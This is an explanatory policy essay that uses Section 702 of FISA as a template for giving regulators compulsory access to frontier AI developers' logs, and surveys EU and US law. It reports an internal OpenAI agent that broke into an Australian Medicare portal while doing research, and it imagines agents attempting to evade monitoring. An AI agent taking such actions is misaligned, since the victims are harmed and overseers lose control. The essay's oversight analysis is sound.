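# Section 702 as a template for mandatory access to frontier AI developers' logs

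## Section 702 and AI developers' logs: the basics

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) was a US surveillance law, in force from 2008 until it lapsed in June 2026. It let intelligence agencies compel American phone, email and internet companies to hand over the communications of selected foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each one. A secret court approved the general rules once a year, and officials then chose the individuals. Orders issued under the law are still in effect.

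AI developers also hold records that a government might want. They can log what users type to a chatbot, what AI agents do on the company's own computers, how a model scores in testing and who logs in to which server. A regulator who wants to know whether a company's systems are safe could ask for a summary or for the records themselves. A law that let the regulator insist on the records would be a log-access regime. Section 702 is a useful comparison because it compelled large technology companies to hand over data for nearly eighteen years, and a fair amount of its history, including its failures, is now public.

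### Targets, providers and agencies

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, gives three conditions for a target in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The target must not be a U.S. person, the government must reasonably believe that the target is outside the United States, and the government must expect the target to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information. A U.S. person is, broadly, a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a US organisation. An agency could therefore target a Belgian engineer in Antwerp if it expected her to have such information, but it could not target her American colleague there, or target her while she was visiting Boston.

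"Foreign intelligence information" covers terrorism, weapons proliferation, espionage and, since 2024, the international drug trade. It also covers information about a foreign power that relates to US defence or foreign affairs, so a target need not have done anything wrong. A trade official, for example, could qualify because their emails contain such information.

Agencies collected communications by selector, an identifier such as an email address or phone number that the target uses. Only the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI could start collection on a selector, and they had to record the facts that justified each selector. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up by a fifth from 291,824 the year before.

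Under Section 702, the government served directives, which were binding orders to assist, on companies that the statute calls "electronic communication service providers". In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which renewed Section 702 and expanded the definition of a provider to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Providers handed over the content of calls, emails and other internet communications. Four agencies could receive this material in raw form: the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center.

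Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent a certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), a panel of eleven federal judges whom the Chief Justice designates. The certification named the categories of intelligence the agencies wanted and came with written procedures for choosing targets, searching the results and minimisation, which means limits on how long agencies keep data on U.S. persons and who may see it. Once the court approved, the directives could go out.

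### Collecting and querying

Much of the argument over Section 702 concerns what happens after the provider complies. Suppose the NSA decides that a shipping agent in Dubai is likely to know about missile parts, and starts collecting his email. The provider hands over his messages, including his correspondence with a freight broker in Houston. The government could not lawfully have targeted the broker under Section 702, but it now has her emails in its database. Collecting her emails because she wrote to a target is called incidental collection.

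Some months later, an FBI agent searches the database for the broker's name. This search of communications the government already holds is called a query. It requires neither a warrant nor a new directive, and the provider never learns of it. The rules require that the search be reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence, and since RISAA the agent also needs a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer. ODNI counts 7,413 such FBI queries about U.S. persons in 2025.

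Collection and querying are two separate intrusions with different rules. Collection targets foreigners and goes through the provider. A query searches data the government already holds, and it can be about an American. Most of the debate is baffling without this distinction, because one side tends to defend collection while the other tends to attack queries.

### How an individual order differs

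Title I of FISA is the older route, and the one that still applies to people inside the United States. The government applies to the same court about one target. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the contents of the application: who the target is, a sworn statement of the facts, what information the government wants, how long the surveillance will last and how it will protect U.S. persons' information. The judge hears only the government's side, but must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account or line in question.

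Under Section 702, the judge ruled on procedures that the agencies then applied, without making a probable-cause finding about anyone. ODNI estimates that all of FISA's probable-cause powers together had 606 targets in 2025. Section 702 had nearly 600 times as many. The court issued three rulings on Section 702 certifications that year, two approvals and one refusal.

That scale is the practical case for approving procedures rather than individual targets, since no court could hear 350,000 applications a year. The argument applies only partly to AI. There are few frontier developers, so a judge could easily review each demand made of each company, but their chatbots have too many users for a judge to consider each one.

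### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, so that it would have to vote again to keep it. RISAA set that date at 20 April 2026. That month, Republican defections in the House defeated both a five-year and an 18-month extension, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress extended the law by ten days. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate declined to take it up. On 30 April both chambers instead passed a second short extension, which The Washington Times (2026) reported was for 45 days. The House vote was 261 to 111.

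President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats turned against an extension, as CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another stopgap and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The sunset clause repealed Section 702 and the rest of Title VII of FISA the next day.

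Collection did not stop, because under the 2008 law any order, authorisation or directive already issued stays in effect until its own expiry date. The FISC had approved a new certification three months earlier, on 17 March 2026. That date comes from a letter by Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner that Senator Ron Wyden read out on the Senate floor, as Nextgov reported in *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026); the opinion remains unpublished. Approvals last up to a year, so Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, says the agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027.

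Before the vote, supporters of renewal had warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, replied that Congress had planned for a lapse, and the Center seems to have been right about the law. Some commentators wondered whether providers would refuse to cooperate, either because the statute was gone or because they feared customers' lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service points out that the transition rule preserves providers' legal immunity as well as their duty to comply. A provider can still challenge a directive before the FISC, and the FISC can still hold a provider in contempt for ignoring one. There is also a precedent from 2008, when a predecessor law, the Protect America Act, expired while the government was still asking the FISC to enforce a directive issued under it. The court held that both the directive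 and its own jurisdiction had survived.

Section 702's sunset clause ended the authority in June but left collection running for another nine months. That may be sensible, but most people would not expect it from a sunset clause, so anyone drafting a log-access law with such a clause should take note.

Once the last approval expires, the government will generally have to return to individual Title I orders. On 6 June Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies find other ways to collect on the targets they stood to lose and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap.

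### The renewal effort

In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director wrote to Congress asking it to restore Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net. WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* reports that, by the government's own figures, over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702 collection.

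Lawmakers disagree about how to renew Section 702 and what the renewal should contain. Senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the new Congress sits in January. The reason for the hurry, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, is that Representative Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House intelligence committee, expects that his own party's incoming majority would pass "a very different 702". Wyden and other critics oppose a renewal this winter without major reforms, above all a warrant requirement for queries about Americans. One bill, H.R. 8035, would extend the old law unchanged, while another, S. 3893, would add the warrant requirement and narrow the definition of a provider.

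Guariglia (2026) objected to the defence-bill route in *EFF to Congress*, written on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By 7 December, dozens of House members from both parties were asking their leaders for a separate vote, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026).

### What an AI developer's logs contain

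An AI developer holds at least four kinds of records that a regulator might want, while an email provider mostly holds one kind that a spy agency wants. The developer's records differ a good deal in whose words they contain. The entries below are invented examples of records that a developer could plausibly keep.

| Kind of log | What one entry might contain | Whose words or actions |
|---|---|---|
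| User conversations | An account number, the time, the model version, a user's question about a lump she has found, the hospital letter she uploaded, the model's reply | An outside person's, and the model's answers to her |
| Transcripts of internally used agents | An engineer's instruction to speed up a program, the model's written reasoning, every command it ran, the files it changed | The company's staff and its models |
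| Training and test records | The settings and data sources for a training run, the computing power used, the finished model's answers and score on a hacking test | The company's staff and its models |
| Security records | A note that an employee's account copied a file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at 2:14 a.m., the machine it went to, the alarm that followed | The company's staff and systems |

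User conversations inherently contain outsiders' words. The other three kinds of log record the company's own activity, but outsiders' words can be copied into them. An agent that answers support requests will have customers' emails in its transcript. A test set may include real chats. A security record may quote the message that got a user banned or list an intruder's network address. A regulator who asked only for test records might therefore receive private conversations unintentionally, which would be another case of incidental collection.

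User conversations are also harder to shield than ordinary messages. As the anoni.net article notes, a provider cannot hand over the content of end-to-end encrypted messages because it cannot decrypt them. A chatbot, however, has to process the user's text in readable form to answer it, so the developer will have readable text to hand over unless it deletes the text or builds special protections.

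The developer's position also depends on the kind of log. When the NSA demanded a foreigner's emails, the email company had no stake in what they contained. A developer who hands over user conversations is in much the same position. But with agent transcripts, test results and security records, the developer is usually the one being examined. It may have reasons to log less or to hand over a flattering selection, which an email company did not. The basic design of Section 702 does not address a provider who is also the target.

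### The question

Whether a log-access regime would repeat Section 702's oversight failures depends partly on what the logs contain. Some of the worst failures involved FBI searches of data the government already held. These included searches with a tool that narrows stored results to chosen people, which the FBI did not record as queries. A regulator with a database of user conversations could clearly fail in the same way. This is much less obvious for a regulator with a database of test scores, where the greater danger may be that the company leaves something out.

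No known law, and no known bill before a legislature, copies Section 702 for AI logs, so any assessment of it as a template has to rely on analogy. Section 702 itself might reach some chatbot conversations because RISAA defines "provider" so broadly, but that access would serve intelligence agencies interested in foreign users. It would give a safety regulator little information about the model or the company.

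## What regulators can already demand from AI developers

Neither the European Union nor the United States gives a regulator an express, general power to demand a frontier developer's logs. The EU comes closest, with a broadly worded power to request information that probably covers many of these logs. American state laws mostly require developers to write reports. The main federal bill on compulsory access would give the NSA the model, but no record of what the model has done.

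### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes the European Commission the regulator of general-purpose models, which are models that can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Commission works through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. (The Act calls these companies "providers". They are "developers" here, to keep them apart from the phone and email companies that received Section 702 directives.)

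The European Commission's current text of *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that the EU AI Act already requires a developer to write, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

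The article doesn't mention logs, but it would be odd to read "any additional information" as excluding them. If a developer's documents describe how it tests models for hacking ability, the test records are the obvious way to check. Agent transcripts and security records could qualify too, for example where the developer has committed to monitoring its agents or protecting its model weights. Demands for user conversations are the hardest to justify. The Commission might need a sample to check whether a misuse filter works as described, but it could hardly show that it needs every conversation.

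*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the documents and information obtained under Article 91 are insufficient, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Office first consults a board of national representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code.

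The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, spells out how far this access can go. Article 2(2) lists:

- APIs and "internal access"
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it.

Access may also include every level that the developer's own employees have, and can go further. The developer must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators.

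Access under Article 92 may not include logs, even though engineers at a frontier developer can presumably open test results and agent transcripts. The regulation concerns access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a record of what a model did last month isn't obviously part of the model. A developer could plausibly give the Commission's experts an employee account for the model but refuse them the archive of past transcripts. Access to the hosting infrastructure makes this less clear, because the same servers may store logs. Article 91 looks like the safer route to existing records, and Article 92 looks better suited to running new tests.

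Article 14 of the regulation also has the Commission define the method and duration when a developer shares information in real time or nearly so. This creates no separate power to demand a live feed, but there would be little reason for the rule if nobody expected to use live feeds. A live feed of agent transcripts would resemble Section 702 collection much more than a request for documents does.

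No judge approves these demands in advance. The Commission decides on them one developer at a time, and a developer that objects can go to the EU courts afterwards. Under Section 702, the FISC at least approved the general procedures first.

Under Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market while it investigates. This requires both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, so a refusal to hand over logs might not be enough.

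The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. However, neither Article 91 nor Article 92 requires a developer to keep raw logs. A developer that deletes its agent transcripts after 30 days may have nothing to hand over by the time the Commission asks. A log-access law would therefore need a retention rule. For user conversations, that rule would mean keeping private material that the developer might otherwise delete.

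### Logs of high-risk systems

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 12*. Developers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the wording before the July 2026 amendments. Article 21 of the Act as adopted requires them to give a national authority access to those logs on a reasoned request.

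National authorities can also ask for source code, but Article 74, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, sets two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and the authority must already have exhausted tests and audits based on the developer's documents, or found them insufficient. The Act doesn't attach these conditions to requests for logs. National law sets the penalties, within the Act's ceilings.

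None of these duties applies yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the rules will cover the operation of a particular product. If a recruitment firm builds a CV-screening tool on a frontier model, the firm will have to log what the tool does, but this won't require the company that trained the model to open its training records or its own agents' transcripts. The result is slightly perverse, since an authority will have a clearer right to the logs of a CV screener than to those of an agent that can write and run code on a frontier developer's servers.

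### Reports and audits under state law

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026).

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the California and New York laws clause by clause with the EU's rules and a federal proposal. Both states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Developers must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

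Kwon and Casper point out that both laws call for summaries rather than evaluation data or raw incident logs, and that neither gives the state an independent way to verify those summaries. Suppose a developer's quarterly summary says that its agents attempted to evade monitoring in "a small number of cases". These reporting duties don't entitle the state to the transcripts, so it can't tell whether there were three cases or three hundred, or what the developer counted as an attempt.

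The penalties are also modest by EU standards. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Paypers reports the same maximum for a first violation in New York, where the law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. One such fine would cost a covered company less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum is 3%.

Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could hardly do the job without reading some of the company's records. But an auditor's access isn't the same as a regulator's, because the state may learn only what the auditor chooses to report.

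### Federal testing and the Warner bill

Federal access is voluntary so far. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in early June 2026, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding's account of the order and the bill that followed. Developers can refuse without being fined, and the testing doesn't involve their logs.

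On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner proposed to make access compulsory. His bill, S.5061, is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or the Secure AI Act. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, "including" its weights, configuration files, runtimes or software libraries. (A runtime is the software that executes the model.)

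This list almost certainly leaves out logs. The bill requires access to the model and describes the listed items as "necessary to operate" it, and the NSA doesn't need old conversations or test records to run a model. A government lawyer might still try to add logs, because the word "including" means the list isn't exhaustive. Configuration files might show the NSA what the developer logs, but not the logs themselves. The NSA could use the weights and software to run its own tests and produce its own records, but those wouldn't show how the model had behaved inside the company.

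The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the security guidance that the NSA's testing is supposed to produce. The Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. King & Spalding note that the NSA couldn't block a release or force the developer to fix anything, and that the bill doesn't cover what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. Incident reports would remain voluntary. The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

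Two other federal bills might open more of a developer's records. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would require developers to supply materials "on request", including code, training data and weights, and this requirement might extend to logs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed as H.R. 9925 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), would give licensed private verifiers unredacted records from the largest developers, and the government could obtain the verifiers' supporting materials on request.

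The table compares the powers, existing and proposed, under which a government would receive something directly from a developer or its verifier.

| Power | Does it reach logs? | Who decides what to ask for | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 91 | Probably, where they are necessary to check compliance | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
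| EU, Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | Doubtful; mainly the model, its code and its servers | European Commission | The same |
| EU, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Yes, a product's automatic logs | National authorities | Penalties under national law |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No, only summaries and incident reports | The statutes fix the contents | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or for a first violation in New York |
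| Executive Order 14409 | No | The developer may decline | Nothing |
| Secure AI Act (bill) | Almost certainly not | The bill fixes the list | At least $100,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, through a private verifier | The verifier, then the government | Up to $1 million a day |

### Models used only inside the company

The best argument for log access is that people outside the developer can't see some of the riskiest uses of AI. When a company releases a model, customers complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. Kwon and Casper add that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including versions trained to comply with any request, and may let these models modify code or start training runs. An internal model that misbehaves can therefore usually do more damage than a public chatbot.

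Many of the rules apply only when a developer releases a model. The Secure AI Act would apply only when a developer puts a model on the market. The 2025 risk-evaluation bill defines "deploy" as letting a model out of the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover internal models. California's and New York's laws cover internal use, but parts of them apply only when a developer uses a model "extensively", which neither statute defines.

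Reports can also lag behind changes to a system. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February. By March it may be considerably more capable, but if the company treats each small change as immaterial, it need not report them until the next quarterly summary. Logs would show the changes as they happened.

The position in Europe is better but still unclear. Kwon and Casper argue that the AI Act probably covers most internal use, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use" and the exemption for scientific research is narrow. But the EU's code of practice calls for a detailed report on a model when the developer places it on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is the developer's general safety framework. Their paper predates the Commission's July regulation, which improves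 access to models but doesn't require developers to announce each one they use internally.

This creates a circular problem, because a regulator needs to know that a system exists before it can ask for the system's records. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. Because there are so few frontier developers, a log-access law could avoid much of this problem by requiring each one to keep a list of the models it uses internally. Kwon and Casper draw a comparison with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. This arrangement may be a better model than Section 702 for an AI company's own records, because a nuclear operator also supplies the data that inspectors use to judge it.

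### The Medicare breach

In September 2026 the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

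OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister complained about how slowly OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

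A regulator with access to the logs seems unlikely to have caught this in June. OpenAI held the records all along and took up to 54 days to find the incident in them. A regulator would have had to search the same billions of runs without knowing what to look for, and probably with far fewer staff. The Commission's enforcement team has 36 people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

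OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, so a simple duty to notify the victim within 72 hours would have cut almost four weeks from the 29-day wait until 10 September. Existing state laws might not have helped. California's definition of a critical safety incident is largely limited to death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the report would have gone to the California government rather than the Australian government.

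Log access would have been most useful after the notification. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", but chose what to include. With a right to the complete transcript, Australian investigators could have checked which files the agent opened, whether it had tried other government sites and whether the claim about patient records was true. So the breach is a better argument for a narrow power to demand particular records after an incident than for routine collection of everything.

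### The developers' objections

Developers do not oppose all compulsory rules. In September OpenAI asked Congress to require incident reports, monitoring for misaligned models and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web observes that a well-resourced developer already does everything on that list, so the rules would burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI. OpenAI would still choose what the government sees under all of these rules. But it has committed to monitoring the full record of what its models do, which suggests that a log-access law wouldn't require it to create the records from scratch.

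The most predictable objection is that access would expose trade secrets, and it is a reasonable one. Training records show which data a company used, what settings it chose and which expensive experiments failed. A competitor could save a great deal of money by learning only about the failures. The people best able to read such records have often worked for a competitor or may do so next. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so the pool of disinterested experts isn't large.

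Security may be the stronger objection. The transcript of the Medicare breach presumably contains working instructions for breaking into a government server. Other transcripts may contain passwords, unpatched software flaws or details of how the company guards its weights. Copying this material to a regulator gives attackers a second place to steal it from, and a regulator that collected logs from every frontier developer would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

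Both objections apply mainly to copying. An inspector who reads transcripts on the company's premises and can't take them away creates much less risk than a government database. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require on-site review and restrict note-taking during its compliance audits. On-site reading is slower and makes it easier for a company to steer the inspector, but for training and test records the lower risk probably justifies these drawbacks.

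Privacy is harder to deal with in this way. A woman who uploads a hospital letter to a chatbot has a legitimate complaint if an official reads it, wherever the official is. She isn't the subject of the inspection and won't usually know about it. Police can already seek a criminal warrant for one suspect's chats, but a safety regulator would more likely want thousands of conversations from people not suspected of anything. The company could remove names and account numbers first, but people often identify themselves in what they write. The privacy objection is much weaker for test records and agent transcripts, provided someone removes the customer material in them.

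## Court approval of general procedures

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of 18 March 2025 is the most useful public record of how the court reviewed Section 702 each year. In it, a judge approved three certifications and described at length what had gone wrong under earlier ones.

### The yearly package

The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) filed the three certifications on 17 January 2025. ODNI (2025) lists their subjects as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments. Each came with targeting procedures for the NSA and the FBI, and with minimisation and querying procedures for all four agencies that could receive raw data. The heads of those agencies swore supporting affidavits. Two of the certifications also included an exhibit identifying targeted individuals and entities.

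The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence had to certify under oath, among other things, that foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the collection. In practice the Assistant Attorney General who runs the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) signed for the Attorney General, as the statute allows. NSD also audits the FBI's queries and reports violations to the court. So the same division signs the application, argues for it and supplies much of the evidence about whether the agencies followed the procedures the court last approved.

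A new package could also change the rules for old data. The 2025 minimisation procedures applied to communications that the agencies had collected under certifications going back to 2008.

### What the judge tests

The judge took the full 60 days allowed for a ruling. The judge first checks that each certification contains everything the statute requires, which is mostly a formality, and then checks whether the three sets of procedures comply with the statute. The targeting rules must be reasonably designed to limit collection to people believed to be abroad, and to avoid knowingly collecting messages between people who are all in the United States. The minimisation rules must limit how agencies acquire, keep and share Americans' private information, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. The querying rules must require each agency to record every search term about a U.S. person.

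The FISC judge then checks whether the procedures comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The amendment doesn't protect foreigners abroad, so the judge weighs the intrusion on Americans who write to them against the government's interest in the intelligence. The judge applies this test to the programme as a whole and doesn't require each query about an American to pass it separately.

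Finally, the judge asks whether the agencies are likely to follow the procedures, and this is where past violations count.

If the court finds the package deficient, it must give written reasons. The government must then either fix the problem within 30 days or stop (or not start) the collection, though it can also appeal. After the March 2026 ruling, which objected to the agencies' filtering tools, the administration had until 16 April to appeal or make corrections, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse*.

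Under Section 702, the judge does not approve individual targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. NSA analysts choose the targets, and the Justice Department reviews their choices afterwards. A judge could approve a good targeting rule and never learn that an analyst had applied it to the wrong person, unless someone in the government noticed the mistake and reported it.

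### Who speaks to the judge

FISC proceedings are secret, and the government is usually the only party. A provider can challenge a directive in a separate case. An American whose emails are in the database has no lawyer representing them in these proceedings. The judge therefore relies on the government to report its own mistakes, and it has sometimes reported them late.

A dispute in the 2025 opinion shows how this works in practice. An NSA system let analysts search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already targeting under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering that defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. Analysts didn't have to confirm that these searches met the Section 702 standard. In September 2024 the judge told the government to address whether the NSA could suspend the practice, and the government replied that suspension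 would "significantly degrade" the NSA's reporting. In December the government concluded that the searches had been compliant all along, because internal policies narrowed the order's definition. The judge thought the evidence didn't fully support this and demanded a better explanation by 1 May, but approved the certifications anyway. The opinion doesn't require the NSA to stop the searches in the meantime.

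The court can get a second opinion from amici curiae, outside lawyers with security clearances. Two amici, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, advised on the 2025 certifications. The judge asked them how broadly to read the new drug-trafficking part of the law, whether the procedures were adequate under the government's reading and, if not, what would fix them. Those questions didn't cover the FBI's compliance record, where an independent look at the facts might have helped most.

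RISAA changed the amici's role in 2024, and two witnesses assessed the changes differently before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 28 January 2026. Klein (2026), in *Review and Reform*, listed the appointment of an amicus in every annual review among the changes that made the FISA process "more searching". Goitein (2026), who works on surveillance law at the Brennan Center, welcomed the presumption that amici would take part but objected to two other changes. Amici may now address only the issues the court identifies, and the court must, as far as practicable, choose people with expertise in both privacy and intelligence collection. She thinks the second rule favours former officials.

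They are both right about what RISAA did. It made an outsider more likely to be present and limited what the outsider could talk about. The limit on topics seems the more serious of Goitein's complaints. A former NSA lawyer may well know where to look for problems, but this is little use if the judge hasn't asked about them.

Amici also can't appeal if the government wins. Goitein supports an amendment that would let them ask the FISC to send questions to a higher court and would give them better access to the government's files. The Senate passed an earlier version 77 to 19 in 2020, but the bill containing it never became law.

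Congress could in theory also observe FISC proceedings, since RISAA lets congressional leaders and the heads of the intelligence and judiciary committees attend or send cleared staff. Klein, who supports Section 702, told the senators that "complicated procedures" from the executive branch appear to have made this difficult.

### The counternarcotics refusal

On 20 February 2025 the FISC refused to approve a fourth certification, for intelligence on the international trade in opioids, cocaine and similar drugs. Congress had added this subject to the law ten months earlier.

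The refusal was based on the definition of foreign intelligence. Information about a foreigner qualifies if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against the drug trade, but information about a U.S. person must be "necessary" to that ability. Suppose the NSA targets a chemical wholesaler in Asia who also sells solvents to a paint factory in Ohio. The factory's orders might loosely relate to the drug trade, since they reveal what the wholesaler has in stock, but they are very unlikely to be necessary for fighting it. An analyst should therefore have a much better reason to search for the factory's name than curiosity about the wholesaler's customers.

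The draft procedures for the NSA and the CIA cited the statutory definition but didn't spell out the stricter test or explain how to apply it. The government argued that the citation was enough and that its staff knew the rules. The judge disagreed, partly because the certification was broad. Targets didn't need any connection to a foreign power, and the judge thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected would not be foreign intelligence.

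The judge also found a gap in the rules on sharing evidence of crime. The NSA needed a senior official's approval to pass on evidence of some American drug offences that had no foreign intelligence value. But this safeguard didn't cover offences involving the drugs that the certification was about, and the judge wanted it to. As drafted, the procedures violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

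The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved them on 9 April, seven weeks after refusing. ODNI fairly describes the grounds for the refusal as "narrow", since the judge had accepted the government's broad reading of what relates to the drug trade and called its interest in fighting that trade compelling. According to Goitein, even in its April opinion the court expressed concern that the agencies might collect more communications of Americans "engaged in purely legitimate business". The refusal improved the rules for handling those communications but did little to reduce how many the NSA would collect.

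The procedures for the three older certifications were just as vague about necessity, but the same judge approved them on 18 March. The judge reasoned that targets under these certifications had to be connected with foreign governments, terrorist groups or similar subjects, so the collection was less likely to pick up irrelevant material about Americans. The judge invited the government to adopt the better wording for these certifications too, but didn't require it.

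### Is the court a rubber stamp?

The FISC's refusal of February 2025 is evidence against the long-standing criticism that it approves whatever the government wants. In January, according to ODNI, the court had also rejected a surveillance technique that the government wanted to use under Title I. In 2018 it found that the FBI's querying and minimisation procedures, as implemented, violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The court also attaches conditions to its approvals. The March 2025 order has 18 lettered requirements, most of them demands for reports. Such demands can change what the FBI does, as when the judge's earlier questions about an FBI filtering tool ended with the FBI switching it off.

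A high approval rate alone would also be weak evidence that the court is lenient. The government can rewrite a package after a refusal, as it did in 2025, so even a strict court might eventually approve nearly every package.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's treatment of violations is the better evidence for the charge. After the 2018 finding, the FBI introduced more training and tighter approval rules, but Goitein notes that the court kept observing "widespread violations" for years. In March 2022 the government told the court that more than 278,000 FBI queries had broken the rules. On 21 April the court approved the next certifications, subject to reporting and other requirements.

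The March 2025 approval followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A coding error had led the FBI to keep about 72 million items, such as emails and chat records, that it should have deleted. Some came from Section 702 and some from other parts of FISA. FBI staff had opened 130,514 of them and shared information from them 193 times. At the NSA, a software change had increased late reports about targets who turned out to be in the United States or to be U.S. persons, from 63 in one three-month period to 889 in another. The judge reviewed these and other problems, noted that the FBI's querying seemed to be improving, and found the procedures lawful "on balance".

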